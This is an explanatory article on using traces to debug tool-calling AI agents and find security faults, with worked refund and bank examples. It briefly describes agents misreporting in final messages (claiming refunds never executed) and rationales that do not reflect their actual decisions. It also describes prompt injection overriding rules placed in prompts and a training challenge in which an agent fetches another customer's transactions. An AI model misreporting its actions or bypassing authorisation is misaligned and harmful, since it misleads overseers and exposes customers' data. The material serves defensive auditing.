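# Tracing tool-calling AI agents to debug them and find security faults

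## Agents, checks and traces

A tool-calling agent is a language model that acts by calling software functions, for example to look up an account or issue a refund. A trace is the step-by-step record of one such run. Developers use traces to debug an agent that gives a wrong answer or takes too long. Traces can also help them find security faults, because these can lie in the order of the agent's steps. For example, an agent might read a customer's record before the requester's identity is verified, or pay out money that has not been approved under any rule.

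### The agent loop

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support agent that order 4417 never arrived, gives an e-mail address and postcode, and asks for a refund. The shop's software sends this message to the model with a list of available tools, here `verify_customer`, `get_order` and `issue_refund`. The model returns a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments. It requests `verify_customer` with the e-mail address and postcode from the message. The software runs that function and sends the result back with the conversation so far. The model then requests `get_order` for number 4417, and the software returns the record. In the third round, the model requests `issue_refund` and the software pays the refund. The loop ends when the model writes a reply without requesting another tool.

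Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract: the developer specifies the operations, the model determines which to request and when, and "the model never runs anything on its own." The developer's program loops as long as each response is marked as a request for tools, and stops on any other marker, such as one for a finished answer, a refusal or a response that hit its length limit. For each tool, the model receives the developer's description and the result the code returns, but not the code itself.

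Real loops are more complicated than the refund example. One response can contain several tool calls, and OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers to assume that it will. Each call therefore has an identifier, which the result must repeat so that the two can be matched. Some tools also run on the model provider's own servers. Anthropic runs web search this way, and the search has usually finished before the developer's program sees the request. So although a shop can add its own check between the model's refund request and the payment, it usually can't check a search request before the provider runs it.

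### What a trace is

Products differ in their vocabulary, but OpenAI's *Tracing* supplies a usable set of terms. A session holds a whole conversation between a user and an agent. A turn is one cycle of work within it, and a message that arrives after the turn has finished starts another. A trace covers the steps in one turn (in some other systems, one agent run). Each step is a span: a timed entry with a start, an end, some recorded data and a pointer to its parent span, the larger step to which it belongs. The root span has no parent and covers the operation from beginning to end. For the refund, the trace might look like this:

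```
Agent (root span)
├── Input screening
├── Generation: requests verify_customer
├── Tool: verify_customer
├── Generation: requests get_order
├── Tool: get_order
├── Generation: requests issue_refund
├── Tool: issue_refund
└── Generation: reply to the customer
```

OpenAI calls one model response a "generation". The indentation shows which step contains which, but a reader also needs the timestamps to tell the order, since steps can run at the same time. In one recorded session that OpenAI describes, a main agent handed work to two subagents, which ran for 24 and 21 seconds and overlapped within a 97-second turn that held 24 spans.

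The boundary between turns can also be misleading. If the agent has to ask for a postcode, the customer's answer opens a new turn, and the identity check may fall in a different trace from the order lookup that depends on it. A lookup with no check in its own trace may therefore be legitimate, and someone has to read the whole session to find out. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provide a conversation identifier that can link the session's traces.

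A trace differs from a plain log mainly in these connections. A log is a series of timestamped messages. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* explains that a message need not belong to a particular user's request and usually lacks context such as where the call came from. On a busy server, one line might report that an identity check passed and the next that order 4417 was read, but the two could concern different customers. In a trace, both entries carry the same trace identifier and point to a parent. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes a trace as a collection of structured logs with context, correlation and hierarchy added.

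The contrast with a final-answer score is sharper, because such a score measures only the result. If the person asking for the refund really did place order 4417, an agent that skipped `verify_customer` gets the same score as one that ran it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works on recording agent behaviour, makes the general point that a correct answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified. Two runs on the same input can also take different steps, so one good run is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. The survey website *Observability, Debugging & Robustness* illustrates this with an evaluation of enterprise agents whose success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when they had to succeed consistently across eight.

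Wang and colleagues caution that a trace showing that one step influenced another does not establish that the first step justified the second. In the shop's trace, `verify_customer` may come before `issue_refund`, and its result may have gone back to the model before the refund. If that result was "no match", the refund was wrong even though the steps ran in the right order.

### Where tracing came from

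Tracing predates language-model agents by years. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described a system that Google had by then run for over two years. One web search could involve thousands of machines, and an engineer who saw that it was slow often could not guess which service was at fault. Dapper attached a shared identifier to all the work done for one request and recorded each unit of work as a span with a parent, so engineers could read the request as a tree. For privacy, it left out the content of the messages. Google also found an unplanned use for Dapper, monitoring whether applications met security policies on authentication and encryption. Sigelman and colleagues thought such measurements gave more assurance than audits of source code, though they offered this as a remark, not a finding. In 2019, the OpenTracing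 and OpenCensus projects merged to form OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such data that Sigelman helped to create. OpenTelemetry reached the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's top level of maturity in May 2026 (CNCF, *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation*, 2026). Its newer conventions for agents, which give standard names to operations such as invoking an agent and executing a tool, still had the status "Development" in April 2026.

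### Three steps, and a decision between them

A customer-service agent that handles personal data typically needs three steps in a fixed order. Input screening, which products often call an input guardrail, checks incoming text and can stop the run. Identity verification, or authentication, establishes who the user is. Data retrieval then fetches the order, account or other information the user wants. Risks related to these steps rank high on the 2026 list of risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the list puts prompt injection (text that diverts a model from its instructions) first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency (agents having more power to act than is safe) third.

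Authorisation belongs between the second and third steps. It is the decision whether this user may have this action done on this data, and people easily confuse it with identity verification. Suppose the customer proves her identity and then asks about order 4418, which belongs to her neighbour. Authorisation should fail even though verification succeeded. An agent that treats a passed identity check as permission for everything afterwards will hand over the neighbour's address, and its trace will still contain a successful verification step.

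The order matters because each step uses the result of the one before it. An authorisation rule compares the owner of a record with the identity of the person asking, and until verification has run, that identity is only a claim. Once the software has returned the neighbour's record to the model, the text is in the conversation and can appear in a reply even if a later check fails. A late check is worse for a refund, because after the payment has been made the check can only report it.

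The same logic applies to screening. If screening finishes after the model has begun requesting tools, it may catch a hostile message too late to prevent its effects.

### Checks in the prompt and checks in code

A developer can put any of these checks in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message, or in code outside the model. That code runs whether or not the model requests it, and it can block a tool call.

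OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* includes an example of the first kind, an authorisation rule written into the prompt that tells the model to refuse any request for information about another user. The model may follow the rule nearly always, but nothing forces it to, and a prompt injection may cause it to ignore the rule. OWASP says authorisation must not be left to the model at all, because such controls need to be deterministic and auditable. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends that the systems behind the tools make the decision and validate every request, a principle known as complete mediation. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives app developers much the same advice. This is all design guidance, so it can't establish how often models break the rules in their prompts, which has to be measured.

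Capability gating uses code to limit which tools an agent can call, so an agent for order enquiries might not have `issue_refund`. Per-call authorisation is finer-grained, and uses code to decide whether each call may run, based on its argument values. Gating would not prevent the improper call in the neighbour example above, because `get_order` is a legitimate tool and only the argument 4418 makes the call improper.

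A developer can also leave the model fewer choices to make. OpenAI recommends that developers not ask a model to fill in arguments that the program already knows. For example, if the order number is settled, the refund function should take no parameters and the code should supply the number. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security because the model can't supply another customer's order number. OpenAI's advice to merge functions that always run in sequence helps in a similar way. If `get_order` includes verification, the model can't run the two steps in the wrong sequence.

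A check written in code can still compare the wrong field, accept a customer number that the model copied from the chat, or guard one route to the data but not another. But a deterministic check gives the same result on the same inputs, so a test that exposes a fault will expose it again. Tests of a rule in a prompt are less conclusive, because the model can follow the rule in a hundred tests and break it in the next.

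The two kinds of check also look different in a trace. A rule in the prompt has no span, and shows only in the pattern of calls the model then requests. A check in code appears if the developer arranged to record it. If a trace has no verification step, the check may not have run, may have run without being recorded, or may have existed only as a sentence in the prompt.

### Attempted and executed calls

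When code can refuse a tool call, the model may request calls that never run. An attempted call is one the model requested, and an executed call is one the software then ran.

In the example of the neighbour's order, the model requests `get_order` for 4418, and the code finds that the verified customer does not own the order and returns an error instead of a record. The trace now contains a request for data that the customer had no right to see, but no such data left the database. This is not a leak, but it matters because only the code prevented one. A blocked attempt is a reason to look at the prompt, the tool descriptions or the model. If an unauthorised call is executed, a check in code is missing or broken, which is the more urgent problem.

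In OpenAI's traces, the model's request to call a tool appears in the output of a generation, and a tool span holds the call and, when available, its result. An empty result field is weak evidence that the tool didn't run, because some products store certain responses elsewhere. The agent's final message is even weaker evidence of what happened, because a model can write that it has issued a refund when no such call was executed, or apologise for being unable to help after a tool has already changed a record.

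### What kinds of evidence there are

Several kinds of evidence bear on how far a trace can take an investigator, and they suit different questions.

- Product documentation can establish what a tracing system is able to record and what it omits by default, though not what a particular company switched on.
- Case reports can show how a real fault came about and whether a trace helped anyone to find it. They cannot give a rate.
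- Benchmark studies can measure how often agents reach the right result through a procedural violation, meaning a breach of a required step or order of steps, whatever the final result.
- Formal checking can determine whether a recorded run satisfies an exactly stated rule, such as "no retrieval before verification". Whether the rule was the right one is a separate question.
- Code audits and enforcement tests can look for routes to the data that lack a check, including routes that no recorded run has taken.
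- Fault-location studies can measure how reliably a person or a program, given a trace of a failed run, picks out the step where the failure began.

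## What tracing systems record

Amazon Bedrock, the AI service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, records input screening, tool use and failures in different types of trace record. This format belongs to Bedrock's original agent service, which dates from November 2023 and closed to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. AWS suggests using a newer service, AgentCore, instead. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2025) describes AgentCore's monitoring as compatible with OpenTelemetry.

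### Amazon Bedrock, type by type

Bedrock sends the trace in pieces alongside the agent's reply. Each piece carries the session identifier, the agent's name and version, and a trace record, as AWS's *Track agent's step-by-step reasoning process using trace* sets out. AWS's *Trace* adds that one record can hold only one type of trace. In simplified form, the start of the shop's refund might look like this:

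```
Guardrail        action: NONE
Pre-processing   isValid: true; rationale: "The user wants a refund"
Orchestration    rationale: "I should verify the customer first"
Orchestration    invocation input: verify_customer(e-mail, postcode)
Orchestration    observation: "match"
Orchestration    invocation input: get_order(4417)
Orchestration    observation: the order record
```

In Bedrock's pre-processing step, the agent puts the user's message in context, categorizes it and decides whether it is valid. The record stores this decision as `isValid` (true or false), with a written `rationale`. Bedrock extracts both from a model's response, so `isValid: true` means a model judged the message acceptable, and a well-disguised prompt injection could get the same value.

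The guardrail record covers a separate filter. Its `action` field is either `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` or `NONE`, and its assessments list any forbidden topics, harmful content, listed words or sensitive information matched in the user's input and the agent's response. The assessments are more useful to an investigator than `isValid` because they identify which policy matched and what the filter did about it. A missing guardrail record does not mean the same thing as `NONE`, since the developer may never have attached a guardrail to the agent.

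Orchestration is the main loop, in which the agent picks actions and reads their results. The rationale is the model's stated reason for the next step. The invocation input contains the function's name and each parameter's name, type and value, including the order number. AWS describes the action in this input as the one "the agent predicts should be invoked", so the input is evidence of an attempted call. The observation contains what came back, such as a function's output, text from a document store or a question for the user. An observation with a function's output is much better evidence that the call ran than the invocation input is.

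Bedrock can pass a call to a Lambda function, which is code that AWS runs on demand, or return control to the developer's own program. The `executionType` field records which. Either way, the trace has no separate field for an authorisation check inside the developer's code. If the check refuses order 4418, the refusal appears only in whatever text the code returns.

A failure record includes a free-text explanation of why a step failed. The caller chain lists the agents that forwarded the user's request, which helps when a supervising agent delegates work to others. It identifies only agents, so an investigator can't use it to determine which customer made the request. Most record types also include the prompt for that step and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. If an authorisation rule exists only in the prompt, an investigator can at least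 confirm that the model received it.

Developers get these records only if they request them. AWS's *enableTrace* describes the setting of that name, which turns the trace on. Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI applications, warns that without it Bedrock returns only the pieces of the final answer. Weights & Biases, another monitoring vendor, can still record the user's input and the agent's reply, but not the token counts or the name of the underlying model. A dashboard could therefore display a trace of the shop's refund that contains none of the three tool calls. Nothing in AWS's description suggests that the setting also affects which checks run.

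### OpenAI and Cloudflare

OpenAI's agent tracing has agent spans as well as generation and tool spans. An agent span groups the work of one agent and can include its instructions. Tool spans can cover the developer's own functions, web searches, commands, and tools on servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Each span has an outcome status, and a failed span can include error details.

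OpenAI lists no span type for input screening, authorisation or approval. If the shop's code refuses `get_order` for 4418, the refusal may appear as an error or as ordinary text in the tool's result, depending on how the developer wrote the function. A timeout can also produce an error. So anyone counting refusals has to recognise them by their wording.

Counting tool spans is also a poor way to measure access to data. OpenAI's 24-span example session has ten tool spans. Six record the agent starting subagents, sending input to one or waiting for them to finish. The other four record a command, two document fetches and a test call to an MCP server.

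The subagents in that session overlapped, so an investigator can't rely on the order of steps in the tree to tell whether one waited for another. Suppose one subagent verifies a customer while another fetches the customer's order. If the fetch starts at second 5 and the verification ends at second 8, the fetch did not wait for the verification, even if the tree lists the verification first.

OpenAI builds the trace after the turn ends, so the customer may get the agent's answer before the trace exists. A program that reads finished traces can therefore report a wrongful refund but can't prevent it. Live session events show progress during the turn, but a check that must stop a call belongs in the code that runs the tool. After an incident, an investigator who exports traces too early may miss the relevant turn, because an export contains only the traces available at the time of the request.

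Cloudflare, whose Workers platform runs developers' code on Cloudflare's network, uses a similar structure but also records approval requests. An `invoke_agent` span covers the turn and contains a `chat` span for each model call, an `execute_tool` span for each tool run and a `tool_approval` span for each approval request. The approval span lets an investigator see whether the shop's agent asked a person for approval before it issued the refund.

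Cloudflare does not specify a field for who approved the call or exactly what they approved. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes tamper-evident records of agents' work that should help investigators find problems such as a mismatch between the approved action and the executed one. If a manager approves a $40 refund and the agent issues a $400 one, the approval span and the tool span are both present and in the right order, so investigators can find the fault only by comparing the amounts.

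Cloudflare also records platform events, such as network requests and database queries, alongside the agent's steps. These events provide a second source of evidence on whether a tool call ran. For example, a `get_order` span that contains a query to the orders database is stronger evidence that the call ran than a span without one.

From October 2026, Cloudflare keeps these traces for three days on its free plan and seven on its paid plan. It may truncate long messages, arguments and results, and it describes traces as "not a complete or lossless record of a conversation". A company that learns of a leak two weeks later will need a copy that it exported to another system before Cloudflare deleted the traces.

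### The fields that OpenTelemetry lacks

Cloudflare's span fields follow OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, and OpenAI exports traces in OpenTelemetry's transfer format. The conventions therefore affect how well one monitoring tool can interpret another's data. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the conventions now have their own repository. Wang (2026), in the vendor blog post *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and says the new repository had no official release as of August 21.

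OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the fields as they stood at the move, including those for the agent, the conversation, the tool's name, arguments and result, and any retrieved documents. The nine standard operation names include `chat`, `retrieval` and `execute_tool`. No field holds a guardrail result, an authorisation decision or a person's approval, and no operation name covers verifying a user or authorising a call.

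The closest field OpenTelemetry has for a guardrail's verdict is a label for evaluation scores, whose example values include "pass" and "fail". OpenTelemetry intends the label for an evaluator's score of a model's response, such as a score for relevance, so a guardrail's verdict stored there could easily be misread by other software as a quality score. Developers can add their own fields, but another company's tools won't be able to interpret them. The conventions are still changing, so a later version may add a field for guardrail verdicts.

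TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* links the gap to who uses the data. Developers get what they need to trace a failure to a particular version of an agent, but auditors have no standard field that records who authorised the agent, under what constraints, and whether those constraints held.

*Observability in Agentic Networking* is a draft extension proposed by a group within Kubernetes, the open-source system for running software across many machines. It adds spans for authorisation and guardrail checks. Their two main fields are `event.action`, which records whether the check allowed or denied the call, and `event.outcome`, which records whether the check itself worked.

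The proposal's worked example shows the distinction. An agent requests `delete_customer_data` for customer 12345, and the request passes through a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The user's role is `support_agent`, which lacks the privilege to delete customer data. No rule allows the call, so the gateway refuses it by default. The trace records the action as "deny" and the outcome as "success", because the check ran properly. Another span identifies the deciding rule, here the default refusal. If the outcome were "failure", an investigator would need to find out whether the gateway let the call through when its check broke.

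In the same example, the agent's own span for the tool call has the status "OK", but the gateway's span beneath it has the status "ERROR". Anyone who collects only the agent's spans could wrongly conclude that the deletion succeeded.

The table compares the fields and spans that each system or proposal defines. "None" means there is no dedicated field or span, though a developer may be able to add one.

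| System or proposal | Screening result | Verified identity | Tool arguments | Tool result | Authorisation decision | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock agents (AWS) | `isValid`; guardrail action and assessments | None | Yes, with trace on | Yes, with trace on | None | None |
| OpenAI agent tracing | None | None | Yes, when present | Yes, when available | None | None |
| Cloudflare agent tracing | None | None | Depends on payload setting | Depends on payload setting | None | Approval span |
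| OpenTelemetry conventions | None; evaluation label is nearest | None | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| Kubernetes proposal | Allow or deny, with the rule | User identifier, not proof of verification | As in OpenTelemetry | As in OpenTelemetry | Allow or deny, with the rule | None |

No system in the table has a field for a verified identity. The shop's agent verifies customers with the `verify_customer` tool, so the evidence appears under tool results. Many customers log in before a chat begins, so their verification happens outside the agent and may leave no span in its trace. The Kubernetes proposal passes along an identifier for the user on whose authority the agent acts. This helps an investigator link the spans to a person, but someone still has to establish that the login behind the identifier was genuine.

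### Payloads and privacy

Suppose the shop's customer has proved her identity and asks about order 4417, but the agent requests 4418, her neighbour's order. A trace without payloads shows a `verify_customer` span followed by a `get_order` span, both completed normally, just as it would for a legitimate run. It doesn't show the wrong order number, nor would it show a "no match" result that should have stopped a refund. Such traces can still reveal a missing or misplaced step, but they are much weaker evidence about authorisation, which usually depends on the values in the payloads.

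Cloudflare's integrations differ in whether they record payloads by default. Its Think framework and `wrapAISDK()`, its wrapper for a common library of model functions, store no message or tool payloads unless the developer turns this on. Flue, another framework that Cloudflare supports, stores messages, system instructions, tool definitions, arguments and results unless the developer turns this off. The same fault in two agents could therefore leave very different evidence in the same dashboard. OpenTelemetry's agent conventions make messages, system instructions and tool definitions opt-in.

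Think and `wrapAISDK()` have separate settings for messages and tools, so a developer can record order number 4418 without recording the conversation. But the tool setting covers both arguments and results, so the trace would also include the neighbour's record. To record only the arguments, the developer would need to use custom spans and add each payload field by hand.

When payload recording is on, the trace store becomes another database of personal information, including names, addresses and whatever else customers typed. OpenTelemetry warns that the message fields are likely to contain user data. Wang and colleagues note that traces can also contain credentials and confidential documents, and caution that without privacy controls the tracing infrastructure can itself become a security risk.

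Screening records can add to this problem. AWS's guardrail assessment for sensitive information has a field for the text that matched, so a filter that keeps a card number out of the agent's reply can copy the number into the trace. The Kubernetes proposal avoids this in its second example, where an agent tries to e-mail a US social security number and a card number. The guardrail span records that the guardrail found those two types of data in the message body, but leaves out the numbers. An investigator often needs no more than that.

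Other kinds of redaction lose more information. OpenTelemetry lets recording software offer users a way to filter or truncate messages, and either can remove the value an investigator needs. The Kubernetes proposal suggests referring to prompts by a hash, a short code computed from the text. Two runs with the same prompt have the same hash, so an investigator can tell whether the prompt changed without reading it. Hashing hides four-digit order numbers less well, because anyone can compute the hashes of all 10,000 possible numbers and see which one matches.

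For authorisation, it may be better to record the result of the comparison, such as "order belongs to verified customer: no". This would expose the fault without storing either customer's details. However, it works only if the code makes the comparison. If the developer forgot the check, the trace will have no such entry, and developers can find the fault from the trace only if it contains the actual values.

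Access to the traces needs the same care as access to the orders database. OpenAI allows trace exports with either a permission to read traces or a broader permission to read agents, so a company that restricts only the first leaves its traces open to everyone with the second. Cloudflare's retention limit of a few days reduces both how much personal data a thief could take and how far back an investigator can look.

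### Who writes the record, and who can change it

Even in a trace with full payloads, some kinds of evidence deserve more trust than others. Wang and colleagues classify the recorded links between steps by "provenance origin", meaning how each link came to exist. The software that runs the agent records instrumented links, such as the fact that `get_order` returned a particular record. People or models add inferred links after the run, such as a reviewer's judgement that the order lookup depended on the failed identity check. The agent itself reports declared links, as when the model writes that it relied on the customer's postcode. A program calculates derived links from the others.

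In their scheme, declared links are the weakest. Bedrock's orchestration trace puts instrumented material (the observation, which comes from the tool) next to declared material (the rationale, which comes from the model). For the `isValid` field, the software can reliably record that a model returned "true", but whether the message is valid remains a judgement.

The accuracy and completeness of instrumented records also depend on the software that writes them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* lists spoofed tool-call records and incomplete capture as threats. A developer's function could write "authorised" before its check has run, and the trace would contain a false entry even if nobody altered it afterwards.

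A separate risk is that someone changes a trace after it is recorded. Under trace assurance, Wang and colleagues distinguish traces that are merely logged, traces that are tamper-evident, so that changes are detectable, and traces that are attested, which roughly means that another party can verify cryptographic evidence of where they came from. The observability and provenance systems in their review were not described as having tamper-evidence, signing or attestation. The systems may still have these features, and the review is a curated one that grew from fifteen starting works. Even so, it suggests that an investigator should assume a trace is an ordinary log unless the operator can demonstrate otherwise.

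An ordinary log is usually good enough for debugging, since the developer has little reason to falsify their own records. It is less suitable for a dispute between the shop and a customer whose address leaked, because the shop holds the trace and could edit, shorten or reorder it.

Several 2026 designs address this with a hash chain. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), which moves authorisation decisions off the machine that runs the agent, every authentication outcome and every decision about a tool adds one row to an ordered record. Each row's hash depends on the row before it:

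```
hash(n) = SHA-256( hash(n−1), n, main fields of row n )
```

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a 256-bit fingerprint, or hash, and finding different data with the same hash is infeasible in practice. If someone changes row 7 from a refusal to an approval, its hash no longer matches its contents. If they recompute that hash, it no longer matches the copy stored in row 8. Correcting row 8 causes the same mismatch in row 9, and so on to the last row. A checking program recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first break and whether a row is missing or altered.

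Someone with full control of the database can recompute every hash and produce a consistent false chain. They can also remove the newest rows, which leaves a shorter chain that still passes verification. To guard against a complete rewrite, the operator of *aiAuthZ* can store the latest hash somewhere that person can't alter, such as a public log that only accepts additions. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* uses a blockchain for the same purpose. A stored hash reveals changes to rows written before the operator saved it, so saving hashes more often leaves fewer rows that someone could change undetected.

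Tamper-evidence conflicts with privacy because a verifier may need data that redaction removes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes a prototype log with a similar hash chain, leaves confidentiality out of scope and recommends adding encryption and access controls when the log holds sensitive data. *aiAuthZ* partly solves the problem: it encrypts stored payloads and computes each row's hash from fingerprints of the content and the decision. The operator can therefore erase the payloads after a set period and still verify the chain. After erasure, the shop could still prove that the system allowed a `get_order` call, but no one could read the order number from the payload.

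Wang and colleagues add that protecting an entry against changes does not make it correct. A hash chain preserves an authorisation decision based on the wrong customer number as faithfully as a sound one. *aiAuthZ* matters for security investigations mostly because it records authentication outcomes and decisions about tools, two of the things that mainstream trace formats have no field for.

### Written rationales

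A rationale is often the easiest part of a trace to read, so readers give it more weight than they should. If Bedrock's trace contains the sentence "The customer is verified, so I can retrieve the order", that proves only that the model wrote those words. The customer may not have been verified, and the model may have looked up the order for another reason.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that written reasoning can persuade readers without reflecting how the model reached its decision. It proposes a causal test in which a reasoning step is trivial if someone can alter it freely without affecting the conclusion. A trace of a single run isn't enough for this test, which requires running the model again with the reasoning changed.

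*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of legal reasoning by models, collects earlier experiments on how models' accounts of their reasoning fail. Models can commit to an answer before they write the reasoning that supposedly supports it. They can also justify an answer without mentioning the part of the input that led to it. In a security investigation, that part could be an injected instruction in a retrieved document.

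Rationales are still useful as clues. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents generally carried out the decisions they stated, and that the failure was in drawing the correct conclusions from their own reasoning. In that study's setting, the apparent rate of mismatch between stated and actual decisions varied by a factor of around ten, depending on whether the researchers took the stated decision from an explicit tag or guessed it from phrases in the text. An investigator who skims rationales for the model's decision is doing something close to guessing from phrases.

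*From Evidence to Action* (2026) proposes checking whether the information available before an action supported it. In its example, refunding a charge requires evidence that the specific charge is a duplicate, is eligible for a refund and is for the requested amount. Evidence about another charge doesn't count, even if the amounts match, and neither does another user's authorisation. An investigator can check this from the recorded tool arguments and results, without deciding what the model was "thinking".

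## Reading a trace step by step

In this constructed example, a bank agent answers customers' questions about their accounts. It screens each incoming message and has two tools. `get_current_user` takes no arguments and returns the signed-in customer's number, which it reads from the bank's login session. `get_transactions(customer_id)` returns the transactions for any customer number it receives. The bank's rules allow customers to see only their own transactions.

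Customer 1 has signed in and asks for her recent transactions. The table shows a correct trace, with times in milliseconds from the start of the turn. The agent turn is the parent of every other span.

| Span | Start | End | Arguments or input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent turn (root) | 0 | 2,100 | Customer's message | Reply to the customer |
| Input screening | 5 | 300 | Customer's message | Pass |
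| Generation | 305 | 720 | Customer's message | Requests `get_current_user` |
| Tool: `get_current_user` | 725 | 760 | None | Customer 1 |
| Generation | 765 | 1,190 | Conversation so far | Requests `get_transactions` for customer 1 |
| Tool: `get_transactions` | 1,195 | 1,375 | `customer_id`: 1 | Customer 1's transactions |
| Generation | 1,380 | 2,090 | Conversation so far | Reply listing the transactions |

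The last two columns exist only if the bank records payloads. In OpenTelemetry's conventions, the result field applies only when the tool ran successfully, so it may be empty for a refused call.

### When a check protects a call

A check protects a tool call if it meets three conditions:

1. It ended before the call began.
2. It returned a pass.
3. It concerned the same user and data as the call.

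In the table, the identity lookup ended at 760 ms, before `get_transactions` began at 1,195 ms. The lookup returned a signed-in customer, and the number it returned matches the one in the call. Input screening also meets the conditions. It passed at 300 ms and covered the customer's message, the only outside text the model had read when it requested the transactions.

A reader has to confirm the pass from the screening check's result, because the status of the check's span can mislead. In OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API*, a span's status is "Unset" by default, and recording libraries should generally leave it that way unless an error occurs. A check that works properly and returns "block" can therefore have the same status as one that returns "pass".

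A trace that meets all three conditions is evidence about only one run. In this agent, no code made the model copy the number 1 from the identity lookup into the next call.

### Why position and nesting don't prove order

A step's position in the list doesn't show whether the next step waited for it, as with OpenAI's overlapping subagents. Even a list sorted by start time doesn't show when the check ended, and the first condition depends on that time.

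Nesting is no more reliable. OpenTelemetry describes parent and child spans as "causally related", which doesn't necessarily mean that one waited for the other. Recording software can use whichever span is active as the parent of a new one. A child span can also start after its parent has ended, or keep running after its parent ends. So if `get_transactions` appears beneath a screening span, it may have started during the screening or after it.

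A check's span can also end before the check does. Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, describes a span that lasted 2.533 ms but started three processes that each ran for over 2.5 seconds. If the bank's screening worked like this, its span could close almost immediately while a second model was still judging the message. The relevant end time is that of the span that produced the verdict.

### When clocks disagree

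Timestamps reliably show the order of events only if the clocks behind them agree. If the bank's screening runs on a different server from the agent, the two clocks may differ by about a millisecond even when synchronised, according to Packt, a technical publisher. In the correct trace, 435 ms separate the identity lookup from the call to `get_transactions`, so such a small difference doesn't matter. But if a check ended and a call began within the same millisecond, the timestamps could show them in the wrong order.

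Some clocks are off by much more. *Opentelemetry* (Paice, 2026) describes a transaction that took 56.5 ms but appeared to take over 26 seconds because a mainframe's clock was about 26 seconds wrong. Jaeger, the open-source tracing system used to view the trace, can correct such errors using the parent-child links.

Jaeger's *Deployment* explains that when the software moves a child span back inside its parent, it has no data on how much of the delay came before the child's work and how much came after. The correction therefore relies on a guess that the two parts were equal, and it puts the child in the middle.

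In the bank's case, Jaeger's clock adjustment could make a correct run look faulty. If the screening server's clock were ten seconds fast, the 295 ms of screening would appear to happen long after the turn had ended. Jaeger could move it to the middle of the 2,100 ms turn, from about 903 to 1,198 ms. Screening would then seem to finish just after `get_transactions` began at 1,195 ms, though it really finished at 300 ms. The same adjustment can also make a check that ran after a tool call appear to have run before it.

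Jaeger marks each span it has moved with a warning that gives the exact size of the adjustment, and developers can turn the correction off to see the original times. Better still, the agent's own program can record when it sent the message for screening and when it received the verdict, so that the same clock times both the check and the tool calls.

### Screening that finishes too late

In the first faulty run, customer 1 sends a message that the bank's screening should stop.

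```
Input screening             0–900 ms   result: block
Generation                 10–300 ms   requests get_current_user
Tool: get_current_user    305–330 ms   result: customer 1
Generation                335–615 ms   requests get_transactions(1)
Tool: get_transactions    620–800 ms   result: customer 1's transactions
Generation                805–900 ms   stopped before any reply
```

The trace shows that the agent started to read the transactions 280 ms before the screening verdict and finished 100 ms before it. By 805 ms the program had also sent the transactions to the model. The customer sees a refusal, so anyone who checked only the final answer would conclude that the screening worked.

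The screening reached the right verdict, but the code that runs the agent failed because it started the model without waiting for that verdict. Released agent software has had a similar fault, and this behavior can also be a default setting. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, which documents the company's JavaScript library for agents, explains that input guardrails run alongside the model and its tools unless the developer chooses otherwise. This saves time, but tools may already have run when a guardrail triggers.

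Setting `runInParallel` to `false` in that library fixes this by making the model wait for the guardrail. In this example, the wait would add about 900 ms to every turn. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and parallel screening when speed matters more. The harm in this run is fairly small because the agent read only the customer's own records and didn't display them. A late verdict on a payment would be much worse. As a compromise, a bank could let the model start early but hold every tool call until screening has passed.

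### An identity check that never ran

In the next run, customer 1 mentions customer number 2 in the chat, and the model uses it.

```
Input screening             5–300 ms    result: pass
Generation                305–760 ms    requests get_transactions(2)
Tool: get_transactions    765–945 ms    result: customer 2's transactions
Generation                950–1,640 ms  reply listing the transactions
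```

The final answer lists transactions but doesn't show whether the agent checked anyone's identity. The trace has no `get_current_user` span, and the number 2 first appears in the customer's message.

The `get_current_user` span could have been lost. Honeycomb's *Common questions when troubleshooting your trace data* warns that spans can go missing at any stage between the application and the screen. Honeycomb's viewer can flag a lost span if a surviving span lists it as its parent, but `get_current_user` has no children, so the viewer would not detect its loss this way. The generations are better evidence of whether the tool was called. The model's first response requests `get_transactions`, and no response requests `get_current_user`. An investigator should also read the earlier turns in the session, in case the lookup happened there.

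The model skipped a step, and `get_transactions` accepted a customer number without checking it. Fixing the tool matters more, because it would still accept unchecked numbers even if the model had better instructions.

Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent is a training application that demonstrates this fault. The security company WithSecure created the original challenge for a hacking competition at the BSides London conference in 2023. The chatbot has tools called `GetCurrentUser` and `GetUserTransactions`, and one goal is to obtain another user's transactions, according to the project description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent*. This is possible because `GetUserTransactions` queries whatever user number it receives, even though `GetCurrentUser` always returns user 1, as shown by code for the same pair of tools in Protect AI's *Secure Agents with Langchain*.

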